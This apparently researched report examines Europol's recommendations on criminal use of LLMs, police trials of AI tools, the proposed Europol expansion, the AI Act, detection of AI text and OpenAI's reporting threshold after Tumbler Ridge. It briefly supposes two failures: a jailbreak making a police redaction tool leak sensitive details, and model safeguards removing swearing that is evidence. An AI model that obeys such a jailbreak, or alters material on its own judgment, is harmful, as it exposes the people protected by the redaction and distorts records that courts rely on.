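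By late 2026 criminals could download capable open models or buy unauthorised access to commercial ones, so they had little reason to pay for a tool like WormGPT. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the new attacks largely to free hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

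## Europol's recommendations and what followed

Europol ended its 2023 report with five recommendations to police forces. In plain words, they were:

1. Raise awareness of how criminals can misuse LLMs, so that any loopholes come to light and the right people close them quickly.
2. Understand how LLMs affect every kind of crime they might touch, in order to predict, prevent and investigate misuse.
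3. Train officers to use LLMs well, which includes judging whether an answer is accurate or biased.
4. Work with technology companies to keep safety a priority and improve it constantly.
5. Consider police LLMs trained on police data, provided that they respect fundamental rights, keep sensitive information confidential and go through checks for bias before anyone uses them.

None of these recommendations is binding, and none has a deadline, a budget or a measure of success. The fifth is especially tentative, since Europol wrote only that forces "may want to explore" it. Police officers can't close a loophole in ChatGPT themselves, so the first recommendation, raising awareness, helps only if the police can get the information to OpenAI and OpenAI acts on it.

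Europol's outlook chapter argued that the people who write the rules that limit a chatbot need advice from specialists to make those rules work. It said police forces and groups that protect children online should therefore be able to help improve the safeguards. This makes sense for fraud in particular, where a software engineer may not recognise a harmless-looking request as one step in a crime. Police experts later helped the AI Security Institute design its fraud scenarios, which is the kind of cooperation Europol wanted, though there is no evidence that Europol's report prompted it.

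Europol circulated the report to national delegations through the Council in May 2023 with only a one-sentence cover note. The note contains no request for a decision or a reply, so governments could read the recommendations without acting on them.

### Police use of language models

Europol's Innovation Lab later published a broader study of AI in policing, which eucrim's *Europol Report* summarises. Like the 2023 report, the study presents generative AI as an opportunity for police and calls for staff training, but it covers the obstacles in more detail. Smaller forces may lack the necessary equipment and expertise, and any evidence that police analyse with AI must withstand scrutiny in court. The 2023 report's fourth recommendation reappears in *AI From Law Enforcement Authorities perspectives*, an undated set of Europol slides that lists safety mechanisms in LLMs as a goal.

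Training special police models now looks less important. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, expect most police tools to use general commercial models, and say that further training on police material is rare. A force can instead connect an ordinary model to its own documents, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches the documents for relevant passages, and the model uses them to write its answer. The force can add new documents without retraining the model. The method makes invented answers less likely but does not eliminate them, because the search can miss the right passage or the model can misuse it.

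Calder and colleagues studied what could go wrong when police in England and Wales use such tools. They identified 15 tasks that forces could give to LLMs within five years, including answering officers' questions about policy, summarising intelligence, drafting witness statements and preparing reports for prosecutors. They also identified 17 risks and gave 42 examples of how these could affect a case. Their main concern was that a case might go ahead when it should not, or collapse when it should have succeeded.

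Hertfordshire Constabulary tried a tool called ADA, which turned interviews into formal witness statements. One statement included the line "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", although nobody had described the woman in the interview. An invented detail like this could make a weak case look stronger, or discredit a truthful witness if the defence notices it.

A mistake in a draft can cause trouble even after it is corrected. The police should list earlier drafts among the unused material in a case, and a defence lawyer could use a faulty one to suggest that the witness had changed their story. In the Hertfordshire trial, officers had to disclose every version of the transcript and statement, which made more work for the police and prosecutors. This extra work may use up the time saved on typing.

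In a more public failure, inaccurate intelligence from West Midlands Police contributed to the decision to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a football match in 2025. The chief constable later wrote that an erroneous result about a match between West Ham and Maccabi had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and that the force had previously thought it came only from a Google search. Europol had recommended teaching officers to assess what a model produces. The force's leaders did not know that a model had produced this result, so they also needed a record of which tools their staff had used.

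Other examples from Calder and colleagues are hypothetical but easy to believe:

- An LLM's safeguards might remove swearing from a transcript, although the exact words could be essential to proving an offence.
- A model might rewrite two officers' statements so similarly that the officers appear to have colluded.
- Someone might use a jailbreak to make a redaction tool reveal or leave in sensitive details.

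These examples do not show how often such errors would occur. People also leave things out of witness statements, and the Hertfordshire evaluation did not compare human and AI statements based on the same interviews. A video search that misses some images of a cyclist may still be useful if nobody has several weeks to watch all the footage.

Europol's history is a reason for caution about police-built models. In September 2021, before ChatGPT was released, ten inspectors from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy watchdog, examined AI models that Europol had been developing. According to Computer Weekly and the investigative outlet Solomon, the inspectors found that staff had written almost no documentation on monitoring the training while it was under way. Eighteen months after the inspection, Europol advised national forces to have "appropriate processes and safeguards"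 before using models of their own.

### The proposal to enlarge Europol

On 24 June 2026, the European Commission proposed a law that would give Europol more money, more staff and much wider access to data. *EU moves to turn Europol into an operational police force* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports plans to double Europol's staff and give it roughly €3 billion over the next budget period. The European Parliament's *New Europol Regulation* puts the additional EU funding at about €1.05 billion.

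In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the European Commission argues that criminals work across borders while police information remains scattered among national systems. It also argues that criminals increasingly use AI and large amounts of data in ways that no member state can match alone. Under the proposal, Europol would run a shared data space where investigators from different countries could work on the same case, and it would supply national forces with new technology. AI is only one of the Commission's reasons, alongside encrypted communications, cryptocurrencies and hostile states.

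The strongest objections concern people who are not suspects. Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) reports that Europol can currently store personal data in its operational system only under categories such as "victim" and "suspect", and only for existing investigations. Under the proposal, it could collect data on people with no link to an investigation and then decide whether the data was relevant. Protect Not Surveil, a coalition of rights groups, similarly objects in *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight* (2026) to the automatic upload of national police data and to a lower threshold for using biometric data such as fingerprints or facial images.

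The coalition also argues that supervision would weaken just as Europol's powers grew. Europol could start some sensitive data processing without the EDPS's prior approval if it considered the work "urgent and necessary", or if the EDPS took more than two months to give an opinion. Some oversight would pass to Europol's internal data protection officer.

The Commission replies that the interference with privacy is necessary and proportionate. Europol would get no coercive powers, and the law would add detailed rules on access, storage periods and logs of who used the data. The Commission also points to its review of Europol's 2022 expansion, which found no evidence of harm to fundamental rights.

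The EDPS took a position between the two. Eunews reported in August 2026 that the EDPS supported a stronger Europol but warned of "serious risks" and wanted stricter limits on why Europol could process data and how long it could keep the data. This is probably the most important criticism, because the EDPS accepts the reform's aim but still considers the protections inadequate.

The Commission's assessment of the proposal did not examine the development of new police technology, on the grounds that this already had broad support. This omission matters for AI. The Commission also wrote that its internal scrutiny board had given the assessment a "positive opinion", but the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2026) rates the draft "positive with reservations".

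Parliament and the Council must both approve the proposal before it becomes law (European Judicial Network, *Revision of the Eurojust Regulation and EIO Directive proposed*, 2026). The Council was still working on it in late October, when a new working paper appeared in a document list published by the Austrian Parliament.

### General-purpose models under the AI Act

One question Europol left open in 2023 was whether the EU's AI Act, then still under negotiation, would treat general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT as "high risk". Europol doubted that this would be practical.

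The EU's final AI Act instead has separate rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. Developers must document how they built their models, and developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their intended purpose, so ChatGPT does not automatically qualify just because someone could use it for crime. The high-risk category includes tools that police use to judge the reliability of evidence.

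The Act may therefore affect police use of LLMs more directly than criminal use. A fraudster running a modified model at home is unlikely to follow documentation rules, but a police force has to comply. Europol warned in a later study that the cost would fall especially on forces that build their own tools, as the fifth recommendation had encouraged. Forces would also have to switch off any existing tools that the Act prohibits. An amendment adopted in June 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

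### Labelling and detecting AI text

Europol hoped that software might eventually recognise AI-written text, but called the accuracy of the tools available in 2023 "very low". OpenAI withdrew its own detector that July because it was not accurate enough.

A better detector would still be of limited use against fraud. Banks, shops and ordinary people also write emails with chatbots, so a recipient who knows that a machine wrote a message can't tell from that whether it is honest. Checking the sender, the link and the request for money makes more sense for phishing. Detection could be more useful for finding networks of fake accounts, where thousands of machine-written comments would be suspicious even if each one looked normal.

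Labelling has a different weakness, because it depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the model. Europol mentioned voluntary guidelines from the non-profit Partnership on AI, under which ten companies, including OpenAI, had promised to tell users when content came from AI. Europol was unsure how much abuse the guidelines would prevent. The AI Act has since required developers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. But it exempts tools that help with standard editing, which might include a chatbot that only corrects the grammar in a criminal's email. Someone using an open model can also try to remove the marking.

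### Reporting users to the police

Europol's last open question was whether companies should tell the police about users who generate harmful content. A mass shooting in Canada made this question urgent.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and six people at a school, then died by suicide, DW reports. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI said that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had considered contacting the police but decided against it because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". The account's activity had raised concern about possible violence, but CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) describes the uses only as "unspecified".

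About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to alert the police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI. Edelson also relays OpenAI's argument that the threshold for referring users should be high, because referring them too often might lead officers to turn up unannounced and distress a young person who posed no danger.

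That is a real drawback, but one terrible case can't show where the threshold should be. A lower threshold would catch more dangerous people, but it would also send police to the homes of more people who were writing fiction, venting or asking for help. It would require closer monitoring of private conversations too, which conflicts with another concern in Europol's report, that stored chats could expose sensitive personal data.

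OpenAI nevertheless changed its rules. By 26 February it had said that under the new rules it would have flagged the attacker's messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). The company also disclosed that the attacker had a second account, according to the news story *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. Banning one account is therefore not a reliable way to cut someone off. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police, which British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

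The case has little bearing on the crimes that take up most of Europol's report. Edelson quotes OpenAI's threshold as a risk of "serious physical harm to others", which someone writing phishing emails or malicious code would not normally meet. Companies may share information about such users in other ways, and OpenAI publicly discloses some of the influence campaigns it finds, but a rule designed for threats of violence does not specify when to report a suspected fraudster.

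Canadian authorities have since sought more than voluntary changes. In September 2026, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026). The province's privacy commissioner also ordered OpenAI to hand over documents related to the shooting. The company was challenging that order by 30 October, according to the agency's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).
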